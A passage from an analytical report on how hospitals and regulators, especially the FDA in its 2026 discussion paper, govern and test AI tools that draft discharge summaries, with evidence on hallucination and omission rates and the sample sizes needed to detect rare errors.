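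| American rule | Who bears it | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospital | Govern, test, monitor and report | Voluntary |
| HTI-1 model card | Developer of certified software | Disclose 31 attributes and manage risks | Ends on 28 December |
| Section 1557 decision-tool rule | Provider receiving federal money | Identify tools that use protected traits and reduce the risk of discrimination | In force |
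| Medicare record rules | Hospital | Keep accurate, authenticated records | In force |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner | Review AI-created records and tell patients | In force |
| California AB 3030 | Hospital, clinic or doctor's office | Label unreviewed clinical messages | In force |

### How Duke approves and monitors its tools

Duke has published more than most hospitals about how it does this. In 2022 Armando Bedoya and colleagues described its oversight of clinical algorithms, which then covered 52 models, in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. Each model goes through four phases, with a review before it can move to the next. Developers first build and test the model on past data. It then runs on live data without affecting care, so the team can compare its output with what happened. Next, a limited group of staff uses it while the team measures whether it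 helps. Finally, the model enters general use, and monitoring continues.

Duke designed those phases for prediction models, and the silent phase is harder to apply to a summary. A hospital can check a readmission prediction within a month, but no later event will reveal that a summary left out a bleed, so a clinician has to compare the summary with the record.

Duke's experience with Scout shows what governing a summariser involves. For about ten months, Duke limited the tool to roughly a third of its eventual users before opening it to doctors and advanced practice providers across the system. Testing exposed the dose errors and the retrieval failure. The team had to sort the logged tasks to learn how often staff used Scout for more than finding and condensing information.

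Duke built Scout, so it could quickly rewrite the prompt, shorten the search window and move the evidence check. At the Dutch hospital, Epic wrote the prompt and the research team could not choose the model. A similar team there might have found the dose errors just as fast, but it would have had to report them to Epic and wait for a fix, or withdraw the feature. Local governance therefore gives a hospital much less control over a tool it buys, as most hospitals do, than over one it builds.

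### Can small hospitals do this?

The main objection to this view is that few hospitals are like Duke. The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. They found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested for bias locally. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models.

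These figures cover predictive models, such as readmission scores, and predate most summarisation tools. The share of hospitals that test summarisers locally could be higher, because hospitals have since set up AI committees, or lower, because checking a summary takes more work than checking a score. About four in ten hospitals using the simpler predictive models had not done the most basic local test, and the poorest hospitals were the least likely to have done it.

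Rare errors are also hard for a single hospital to detect. Suppose a tool makes a serious medication error in one summary out of 500. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a hospital would have to check about 1,500 summaries against the full record. At 20 minutes each, that would take a clinician 500 hours. A hospital that discharges 3,000 patients a year would need half a year's summaries.

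By the same arithmetic, local testing is much more practical when errors are common. If a hospital keeps its drug decisions in a type of note that the tool does not collect, the resulting error might affect one summary in 20, and checking 60 summaries would give a 95% chance of finding it. One clinician could do that in a few days. Small hospitals can therefore reasonably look for faults in their own set-up, a job nobody else can do for them, but they can't establish that an error is rare. That needs testing pooled across many hospitals, by the supplier, a regulator or a shared body.

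Some of the guidance allows for this. The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to scale monitoring to their setting and to use their existing quality and safety teams. In England, hospitals without the skills to meet DCB0160 can ask for help from their integrated care board, which plans NHS services for the area. In its July letter, NHS England also promised national support and a centre of excellence to spread what experienced hospitals have learned.

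American policy is moving the other way. Under HTI-1, a small rural hospital had access to the same model card as a large academic one without negotiating for it. From 28 December, each hospital has to get that information through its own contract, and a 40-bed hospital has little leverage over its record system supplier.

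## The view that generative tools should be examined like clinicians

A 40-bed hospital cannot check thousands of summaries, but a regulator could require the maker to do it once for every hospital. Deciding what to check is harder. Device regulators have traditionally expected makers to run software on a representative sample of its likely inputs. That works for a program that reads a mammogram and returns a score. A discharge tool reads a whole hospital stay, no two stays are alike, and the model may describe the same stay differently each time. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA conceded that the range of inputs and outputs for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

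Supporters of this view point out that nobody tests doctors on every possible patient either. Examiners test a sample of what a doctor must know, senior colleagues supervise the first years of practice, and licensing bodies can later check that the doctor is still competent. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cites three proposals: one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). The FDA summarised two recent studies as finding generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. The alternative in those studies is modelled on a medical career, with training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

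Examining language models like doctors has limits. An examination reveals a lot about a doctor partly because human abilities tend to go together, and somebody who can manage kidney failure can almost certainly copy a dose from a note. Duke's Scout could summarise complicated records and still add up doses incorrectly. An examination for language models therefore has to include tasks too basic to set a medical student. A vendor can also change the model inside a tool overnight, so a pass may not stay valid for as long as a doctor's would. However, the vendor can rerun the whole examination after every change, which no medical school could do with its graduates.

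### The status of the FDA's paper

The FDA's 30-page discussion paper of 18 August 2026 contains 26 questions. The FDA states on its website that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away, because the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. In the meantime the agency set policy case by case, authorising the first plans for pre-agreed software changes in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority. Makers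 of generative tools may likewise learn the real standard from the first few authorisations.

The FDA also did not settle which tools are devices, which is the most important question for tools that only summarise records. It "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and it accepted that some or all of the generative functions now used in healthcare may fall outside its focus, but did not list them.

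Lawyers interpret the gap differently. Covington concludes that the paper does not clarify it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that consider their tools exempt to reconsider, including makers of documentation tools "that also generate clinical content". That advice seems sensible for Version B or C of the discharge tool and premature for Version A. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the January 2026 guidance on decision support still applies. The paper therefore does not change how American law treats any of the four versions.

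### The two axes

The FDA would place each generative function on a grid. One axis measures how far the function directs or takes action, and has four positions. The first is information that doesn't direct action, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event. The second is information that does, such as strong advice to go to an emergency department. The third is action under a clinician's supervision, such as prescribing a drug or starting a set of orders, and the fourth is the same kind of action without supervision.

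The other axis measures how badly a wrong output could hurt somebody who relied on it. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on chest pain or on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, although it is only information. Severity also varies among actions, so the FDA rates software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

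An output moves gradually from informing to directing as it becomes more specific, personalised or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whether to rate functions intended for patients as riskier, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. A hospital that uses one model to write both the GP's letter and the patient's copy might then need more evidence for the patient's copy.

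The four versions' places in the table are inferred from the FDA's examples, on the assumption that each version is a device. Version A probably is not.

| Version | How far it directs or takes action | How bad a wrong output could be | What could change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts the summary | Information, mostly non-directive | Severe, if the drug list is wrong | A follow-up plan that reads as an instruction |
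| B: ranks problems and describes trends | Between non-directive and directive | Severe, if the ranking plays down a bleed | Trends that a doctor cannot check |
| C: suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Information that directs action | Severe for an anticoagulant, limited for a skin cream | Accepting the suggestion also places the order |
| D: files and orders on its own | Action with no supervision | Severe for an anticoagulant, lower for a routine blood test | A doctor approves each order first |

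Version A is low on one axis and can be high on the other. But the FDA would use the grid only for tools that already qualify as devices, so it would not place Version A on the grid just because a wrong drug list is dangerous.

A summary can also become directive by copying an instruction. "Restart the anticoagulant after two weeks" is a specific instruction to the GP about one patient, even though a specialist wrote it first. It is unclear whether repeating such an instruction would count as directing action, but if it does, nearly every useful discharge summary is directive.

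The FDA's concern about measurement and signal-processing functions is the important detail for Version B. The agency may rate these functions as having more serious consequences because users often cannot verify the basis of the output. A trend that the tool calculates from hourly oxygen readings could fall into this group, but three creatinine values printed beside the word "worsening" probably would not.

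So far the grid has no practical effect. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained what evidence each region would require or how the regions correspond to its existing Classes I, II and III.

### What the examination would cover

The FDA calls the first stage benchmarking, which means running many tests outside patient care with fixed tasks and datasets. The maker would test the finished product as hospitals will use it. In the Dutch hospital, that would mean testing Epic's retrieval, prompt and model together, because testing GPT-4o alone would not show that retrieval had missed a note.

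The FDA lists ten elements and would choose which ones to apply based on each device's purpose and risk. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the discharge tool.

| Element | What the FDA would test | Example for the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Timely escalation, without over-reassurance or false alarms | Puts the recent bleed where the next doctor will see it |
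| Staying within scope | Resistance to prompts that push the device beyond its job; refusing too much also fails | Declines to diagnose but still answers questions about the record |
| Calibration | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Flags that two notes disagree about the anticoagulant |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Guidelines, contraindications, interactions | Keeps a documented drug allergy in the summary |
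| Gathering and analysing information | Completeness, follow-up questions, settling too early on one explanation | Finds the later ward-round entry as well as the clerking note |
| Quantities and measurements | Dosing by weight or kidney function, unit conversion, implausible values | Copies a dose from prose without totalling it wrongly |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, and whether users trust the output too readily | Words the patient's copy so that the patient can follow it |
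| Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased inputs, changes in their order | Gives the same drug list each time for the same record |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy levels | Works equally well when an interpreter took part in the consultation |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible steps | Waits for a doctor's approval before ordering a drug |

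These ten elements are better suited to tools that answer questions than to tools that summarise records. Omitting a fact would presumably count against task fidelity, but none of the elements is mainly about omissions.

Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, makes a related criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Lenz argues that pass marks should follow from a written statement of what the product has to do, and that the FDA has not discussed how makers should write one for a generative device. For example, doctors could easily disagree about whether a discharge summary must mention low potassium that staff corrected on the second day, and examiners cannot mark its omission as an error until somebody settles the question.

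Lenz also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, so what the FDA is asking for may be less new than the comparison with doctors suggests.

### Who would mark the answers

A written summary has no single correct version, so somebody has to judge each one. The FDA would expect makers to set their methods and pass marks in advance and to base the marking scheme on clinical guidelines or expert review. The judges would have to be independent of the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment, which would allow comparisons between products. Public test sets are less suitable because a model may have seen the answers during training.

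The judge may be a language model, and the same independence requirement would apply to it. For a tool built on GPT-4o, that would presumably rule out a judge from OpenAI.

Since 2024, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market, has asked the FDA to accept model judges. It argues mainly on grounds of cost, since clinicians could mark 1,000 reports to train a judge that would then mark the next 9,000. It proposed that experts audit the judge, with a target of more than 95% acceptance, and that another model check the judge's work.

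An acceptance rate is a poor safeguard when serious errors are rare. Suppose again that one summary in 500 contains a serious medication error. A judge that approved every summary would be right about such errors 99.8% of the time but catch none of them. A maker would have to test its judge on summaries with known errors, including plausible ones like Duke's dose totals.

### From old records to a clinical study

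Benchmarks cannot show how a device performs in a real hospital, so the FDA adds clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the device processes real past inputs, with synthetic ones where data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment, in which it runs on live cases but nobody caring for the patient sees the output.
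3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The FDA might not require a prospective study in every case. For Version A, retrospective evaluation is the natural starting point because hospitals hold thousands of completed stays with full records to check against. Shadow deployment resembles the silent phase at Duke and has the same weakness for summaries. Actors would be more useful for testing an AI scribe, because the script shows exactly what the note should contain.

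Only a prospective study could show what doctors do with the drafts in practice, including whether they delete the anticoagulant. A maker that stopped at the fourth step would have evidence about the tool's text but very little about the patient's care.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests comparing a device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is the stricter standard for a discharge summary, because several doctors with time to read the whole record would probably write a better summary than a single doctor at the end of a shift. The median clinician is closer to what patients get today. But a tool could match the median doctor on average and still make a kind of mistake that doctors rarely make, so an average score would not be enough.

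Lenz finds the five methods reasonable and familiar from other devices, and expects the difficulty to be in the sample sizes and statistics. The FDA has asked for advice on both.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA's most contentious question is whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once it is on sale. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and checking whether performance drifts as patients, data or models change. It also asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring. Under a predetermined change control plan, makers could agree some changes with the FDA in advance and make them without a new application.

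Innolitics strongly favours trading premarket study for monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before the first sale. Monitoring, it says, finds failures that nobody predicted, and companies can pay for it from revenue. Innolitics is paid by companies that want to sell such devices, but its argument about unpredicted failures is sound. The FDA is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

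The three kinds of monitoring are not equally useful for summaries. Repeating the benchmarks would show if a new model performed worse, but would not reveal a fault that the benchmarks had already missed. Drift monitoring can also miss a fault that was present from the tool's first day in use, such as omitting the same kind of fact. Only clinicians who compare real summaries with their records would find such faults, and that is the slowest of the three methods.

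A maker, unlike a single hospital, could spread this work across many sites. If 100 hospitals shared the 1,500 checks needed to find a one-in-500 error, each would review 15 summaries, which would take a clinician about five hours. But if each hospital discharges 3,000 patients a year, a tool with that error rate would produce about 50 summaries with a serious medication error every month across the group. Unless doctors caught them all, some of those errors would reach patients before anyone identified the fault. Spreading the checks this way therefore makes sense only if review starts on the first day of use and somebody has the power to stop the product.

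It is unclear whether the FDA will accept the trade or can enforce its side. Lenz notes that the agency's earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allowed postmarket data to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Current quality rules require makers to test again when they change a design, but a generative device can get worse without any deliberate change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening".

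### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device firms all commented.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, accepted the grid but wanted to limit its effects. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) called the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar devices differently. The Chamber also warned that sharp steps between regions would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. This seems likely, since device law already gives makers such incentives.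 For example, an American maker can protect its exemption by keeping hourly readings away from the model.

The Chamber opposed using the grid as an unofficial new classification system and wanted the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device at all. It also disliked the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and asked for tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. The Chamber is right about this for summarisers, because a high score on medical knowledge is weak evidence that a tool will find one ward-round entry in several hundred pages.

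Device companies want different things from the FDA. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that after a 2024 FDA advisory meeting AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued that the agency already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency's review pathways needed updating. More recently, Elad Walach, chief executive of the imaging company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, who runs UpDoc, praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules or a reaction against bad actors.

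Patient and provider groups want companies to be more clearly responsible. Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that it wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. That would break with the intended-purpose test. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance.

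Other critics doubt that the FDA has the authority to examine tools this way. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question its power over devices that can do a doctor's work, and expect confusion among regulators. States license doctors, so a federal agency that examined software "like a clinician" could seem to be taking over their role. The objection is strongest against Version D, which acts in the doctor's place, and much weaker against the testing itself, because the FDA would still be assessing a product. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals fit existing processes but the monitoring proposals may need new powers.

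Version A faces a simpler obstacle. If a summariser is administrative software, Congress has already excluded it from device law, so the FDA could not require an examination without new legislation.

### Has the FDA already authorised a generative device?

In September 2026 a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative device. But Innolitics reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared a language-model product from UpDoc that follows up with patients between visits. The clearance (K253281) came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

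The two statements are probably compatible, depending on what counts as a generative device. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as one in which fixed rules produce the medical output and the language model only talks to the patient. The FDA may regard such a product as a rule-based device with a conversational front end. On a literal reading of the discussion paper, however, any model that generates text is generative AI, wherever it sits in the product, which would make the spokesperson's statement wrong or at least too broad. Either way, the FDA has not publicly cleared a device whose medical judgement comes from a language model.

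The FDA has granted breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. The designation gives a developer closer contact with the agency and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the device. A third tool, from Modella AI, analyses pathology images together with clinical data. The X-ray tools are the closest of the three to a summariser, but they read the image themselves, which goes far beyond condensing what a radiologist wrote.

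Makers of Version C might get through review by following UpDoc's design, in which the model writes the prose and fixed rules calculate the dose. This would prevent some errors, including the wrong totals at Duke if the rules did the arithmetic. It would not help in the anticoagulant case if the rules took the drug list from the model's summary.

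## How often summaries are wrong, and how much testing shows it

Treating a summary as paperwork makes sense only if it is faithful to the record. Researchers in several hospitals have measured how often summaries contain errors. They usually find omissions at least as common as hallucinations, and clinicians judge most errors of either kind to be harmless. But the studies are too small to show how rare dangerous errors are.

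### Statements that the record does not support

The best evidence on discharge summaries comes from a pilot at Stanford's hospital between August and October 2025. Stanford University (2026) presented the pilot as showing that the AI-written summaries were safe. Every night, a tool using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries for one inpatient medicine unit from admission and progress notes. Physicians received the drafts by email and could ignore them. They used the AI's text in 219 of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They thought that, if nobody edited the summaries, 88 of the 100 had no potential for harm, one would probably have caused moderate harm, and none threatened severe harm.

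"Safe" slightly overstates the evidence. The physicians gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they had used but only 7% of those they had not, and a doctor who ignored a draft because it was bad may not have reported the problem.

Another Stanford tool, ChatEHR, lets staff ask questions about a patient's whole record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, examined 719 summaries that staff requested in routine use between September and December 2025. The average summary contained 2.33 unsupported statements, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half had at most one. The team also reviewed errors from an earlier trial period by hand. Most involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory results, who had done what, or the overall plan (for example, describing tests for a lung problem as tests for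 a heart problem).

The two Stanford results are very different, probably because the errors were counted differently. A language model checked the ChatEHR summaries passage by passage, whereas the physicians in the pilot reported the errors they noticed. Busy physicians miss errors, and a model that checks every passage flags some that are correct, so the true rate could well lie between the two.

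At the Dutch hospital, blinded clinicians noticed no hallucinations in 292 summaries from Epic's tool. However, the clinicians did not have the patients' records, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge, so they could have spotted an implausible statement but not a plausible false one, such as the anticoagulant in the test case.

### What the summaries leave out

The newest measurement of omissions, in *OmitEHR* (2026), is the most worrying. The paper describes a method for finding and ranking facts that a summary may have missed. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 model-written hospital courses, the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. In 24 of the 25, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission, and the average was 2.84 per summary.

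By contrast, only 20 of the 292 Dutch summaries (6.8%) scored two or less out of five for completeness. Of those 20, ten lacked part of the clinical course, nine lacked the management plan and five lacked medication details. The two studies probably differ more because of their methods than their tools. The Dutch reviewers saw only the finished text, while the OmitEHR reviewers worked from a list of things that might be missing, which makes omissions much easier to confirm.

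Clinicians also disagree about what is clinically meaningful. Of the 250 candidates, 141 seemed meaningful to at least one of the two clinicians, but only 71 to both. A measured omission rate therefore depends partly on who judges the omissions.

For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by an Epic tool at UC San Diego. The physicians complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinated or wrong information five times. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could take in only 8,192 tokens, which explains some of the gaps but not all. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a note in the model's input mentioned it.

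Asgari and colleagues did the most detailed count of errors. They ran transcripts of mock primary care consultations through 18 versions of their own note-writing system, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

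| | Sentences checked | Errors | Share of sentences | Major errors | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 0.64 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of the notes and the other a share of the transcripts. Counting errors per note avoids this problem. A larger share of hallucinations than of omissions were major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three times as many major errors. A hospital record is far longer than a consultation, so a summariser has to leave out much more and has more chances to omit something important.

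Clinicians who rate individual errors generally find little potential for harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reported hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, according to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). The average potential for harm was low, but that is not very reassuring, because one wrong anticoagulant among a hundred trivial errors would barely change the average. At UC San Diego, one of the five hallucinations or errors gave the wrong severity for a patient's narrowed heart valve, which could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment.

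### How the tools compare with doctors

Doctors make mistakes in these documents too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared summaries written by physicians and by a language model for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Attending physicians judged the summaries without knowing who had written them and found no significant difference in overall quality, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. The model's summaries were more concise and coherent, and the physicians' were more comprehensive.

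The Dutch study came to nearly the same result with a different tool and language. The model's summaries and the doctors' both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The model's scored higher on conciseness and lower on completeness, and these differences offset each other in the total. They averaged 124 words, against 204 for the doctors'. Asked whether they would trust each summary in routine care, both reviewers said yes to 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Both said no to nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'.

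Completeness matters more than brevity in a discharge summary, because a GP can skim a long letter but cannot recover a missing fact. The nine rejected summaries are therefore probably more informative than the equal totals. Mehri and colleagues considered the tool documentation support, and therefore not a medical device under EU law, so no notified body had to decide whether nine rejections in 292 were acceptable.

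Other comparisons favour the models. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised hospital course summaries from 100 general medicine admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the text in the model's versions and 44.8% in those written by physicians. The researchers took the smaller revisions as a sign of higher quality, though physicians may also have changed less because the model's errors were harder to see.

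The idea that models can match doctors at this task comes mainly from a 2024 preprint by Van Veen and colleagues. *Clinical Text Summarization* reported that adapted models made things up less often than human experts did. It tested summaries of radiology reports and other clinical texts, which is a different task from finding one ward-round entry in the record of a long stay. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the real task. At Duke, 20 staff from seven specialties completed 200 cases, half with Scout and half with the record system alone. They finished 37.6% faster with Scout, and senior physicians who did not know which method they had used rated the work as no less accurate. Yeh and colleagues report that it was also more complete.

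This is good evidence that a careful person with Scout does at least as well as one without it. It is weaker evidence about Scout's own text, because the researchers told participants to verify their work. The trial also could not detect rare errors. It was designed to rule out an average drop of half a point on a ten-point scale, and a few dangerous mistakes among 100 cases might not lower the average that much.

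### Scales, sentence checks and model judges

Most of these studies used rating scales, which are quick but depend on the rater. The best-developed scale for this purpose is the PDSQI-9. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how researchers adapted it to problems typical of language models, including hallucinations, omissions and stigmatising language. The scale also covers organisation, clarity and usefulness. It is useful for comparing two tools but less useful for safety decisions, because a well-organised summary with one dangerous error can still get a good total score.

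Raters also disagree. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated summaries from an American research database. Their agreement was moderate on most questions, but the estimates were uncertain enough that it could have been poor. The surgeons gave the lowest possible score for correctness 17 times, but 14 of those scores were for cases that seemed at first to have the wrong date for a day after surgery. A single question of interpretation can therefore change a tool's accuracy score considerably.

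Checking each sentence against the source, as Asgari and colleagues did, gives a count that other people can repeat, but it is slow and the result depends on how strictly the checkers define a hallucination. Suppose a record lists insulin and repeated high blood sugar but never uses the word "diabetes", and the summary says the patient has diabetes. A strict checker would count this as a hallucination, while a doctor might call it an obvious inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which appears to come from a documentation vendor, argues that many published rates rely on too strict a definition, which counts medical inference as fabrication.

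The argument that unsupported statements can be clinical reasoning is reasonable as a point about measurement, but it is awkward for a supplier that wants its product to count as documentation, because it implies that the tool interprets the record.

The alternative to a clinician is a model judge. Stanford's judge for ChatEHR, which adapts a published method named VeriFact, works as follows:

1. Software splits the summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters.
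2. For each passage of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 passages of the record that are closest in meaning.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether those passages support every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage.
4. The model sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies, and rates the worst harm that the unedited summary could cause.

If the search in step 2 misses the passage that supports a true statement, the judge will count the statement as an error. Duke's experience suggests that these false alarms are common. Its team used a modified version of the same method, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and checked some of the output by hand. Gao and colleagues report that the chart supported most of the claims the judge had flagged as errors. Stanford's 2.33 unsupported statements per summary may therefore be too high, perhaps by a lot, although Stanford used a different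 judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that correlated model judges' scores with those of experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and clinical summaries were among the tasks at the upper end. But correlation only shows that the judge ranks summaries in roughly the same order as an expert. A judge that scored every summary two points higher than the expert did would correlate perfectly with the expert and still pass summaries that the expert would fail.

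The Stanford method cannot find omissions because it starts from what the summary contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this problem "omission blindness". To find an omission, a judge has to read the whole record and decide what mattered. In the OmitEHR comparison, a pipeline using GPT-5-mini found an omission that both clinicians confirmed in only 12 of the 25 summaries, half as many as the specialised method.

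One way round this is for clinicians to list the necessary facts for each patient first, so that the judge only has to check for them. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a similar approach, scoring summaries by whether they contained particular facts, and concluded that a jury of models could replicate expert judgement. The method can detect that a summary has left out a fact, such as a bleed, only if someone has listed that fact.

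Researchers at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London considered cases in which the judge may be less accurate than the model that wrote the summary (*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, 2026). A hospital that upgrades its summariser may therefore have to upgrade the judge and check it again.

### What studies should report

TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 extension of an older guideline for reporting prediction models, asks researchers to report the details others need to interpret a result, including the model and its version, the prompts and settings, the data, who judged the output, and how far the judges agreed. Hospitals that buy their tools cannot always supply all of this, because a vendor such as Epic may keep its prompt confidential. TRIPOD-LLM does not set a minimum sample size or an acceptable error rate, so a study could follow it completely and still be too small to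 support the claim that a tool is safe.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 such studies. Only two had tested the model on data from another institution or population, and only one had analysed the risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a buyer could learn almost nothing from the range without knowing what each study had counted.

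### From a rate per sentence to a rate per summary

Some of that variation comes from the unit used to report errors. The hallucination rate of 1.47% is per sentence, and a discharge summary has many sentences. If errors are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence summary contains no hallucinations is 0.9853^20, or about 74%, so about 26% of such summaries contain at least one. The notes that Asgari and colleagues tested averaged 29 sentences, and at that length the figure is 35%. For major hallucinations alone, at 0.65% per sentence, about 12% of 20-sentence summaries contain at least one.

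This also makes the emergency department result look less extreme. If those summaries had 20 sentences too, a hallucination in 42% of the summaries would mean an error in about 2.7% of sentences, less than double the rate Asgari and colleagues found.

Errors are probably not independent, however. A model that confuses two admissions will get several sentences wrong at once, so the same number of errors would fall in fewer summaries. If hallucinations always came in groups of four, only about 7% of 20-sentence summaries would contain any. Studies should therefore report error rates both per sentence and per summary, since a hospital cannot work out from the rate per sentence alone how many of its patients will get a faulty letter.

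### How many summaries a test needs

The earlier figure of 1,500 summaries for a one-in-500 error comes from the rule of three, which also shows how much can be learned from a test that finds no errors. If a serious error occurs in a fraction *p* of summaries, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries are all free of one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, a tester who finds no serious errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, hence the rule's name.

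Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of summaries takes about 300 reviewed summaries with no serious errors. Showing the same for 0.1% takes about 3,000. Finding one error raises the requirement for the 1% claim to about 470, and finding two raises it to about 630. These figures assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the figures double.

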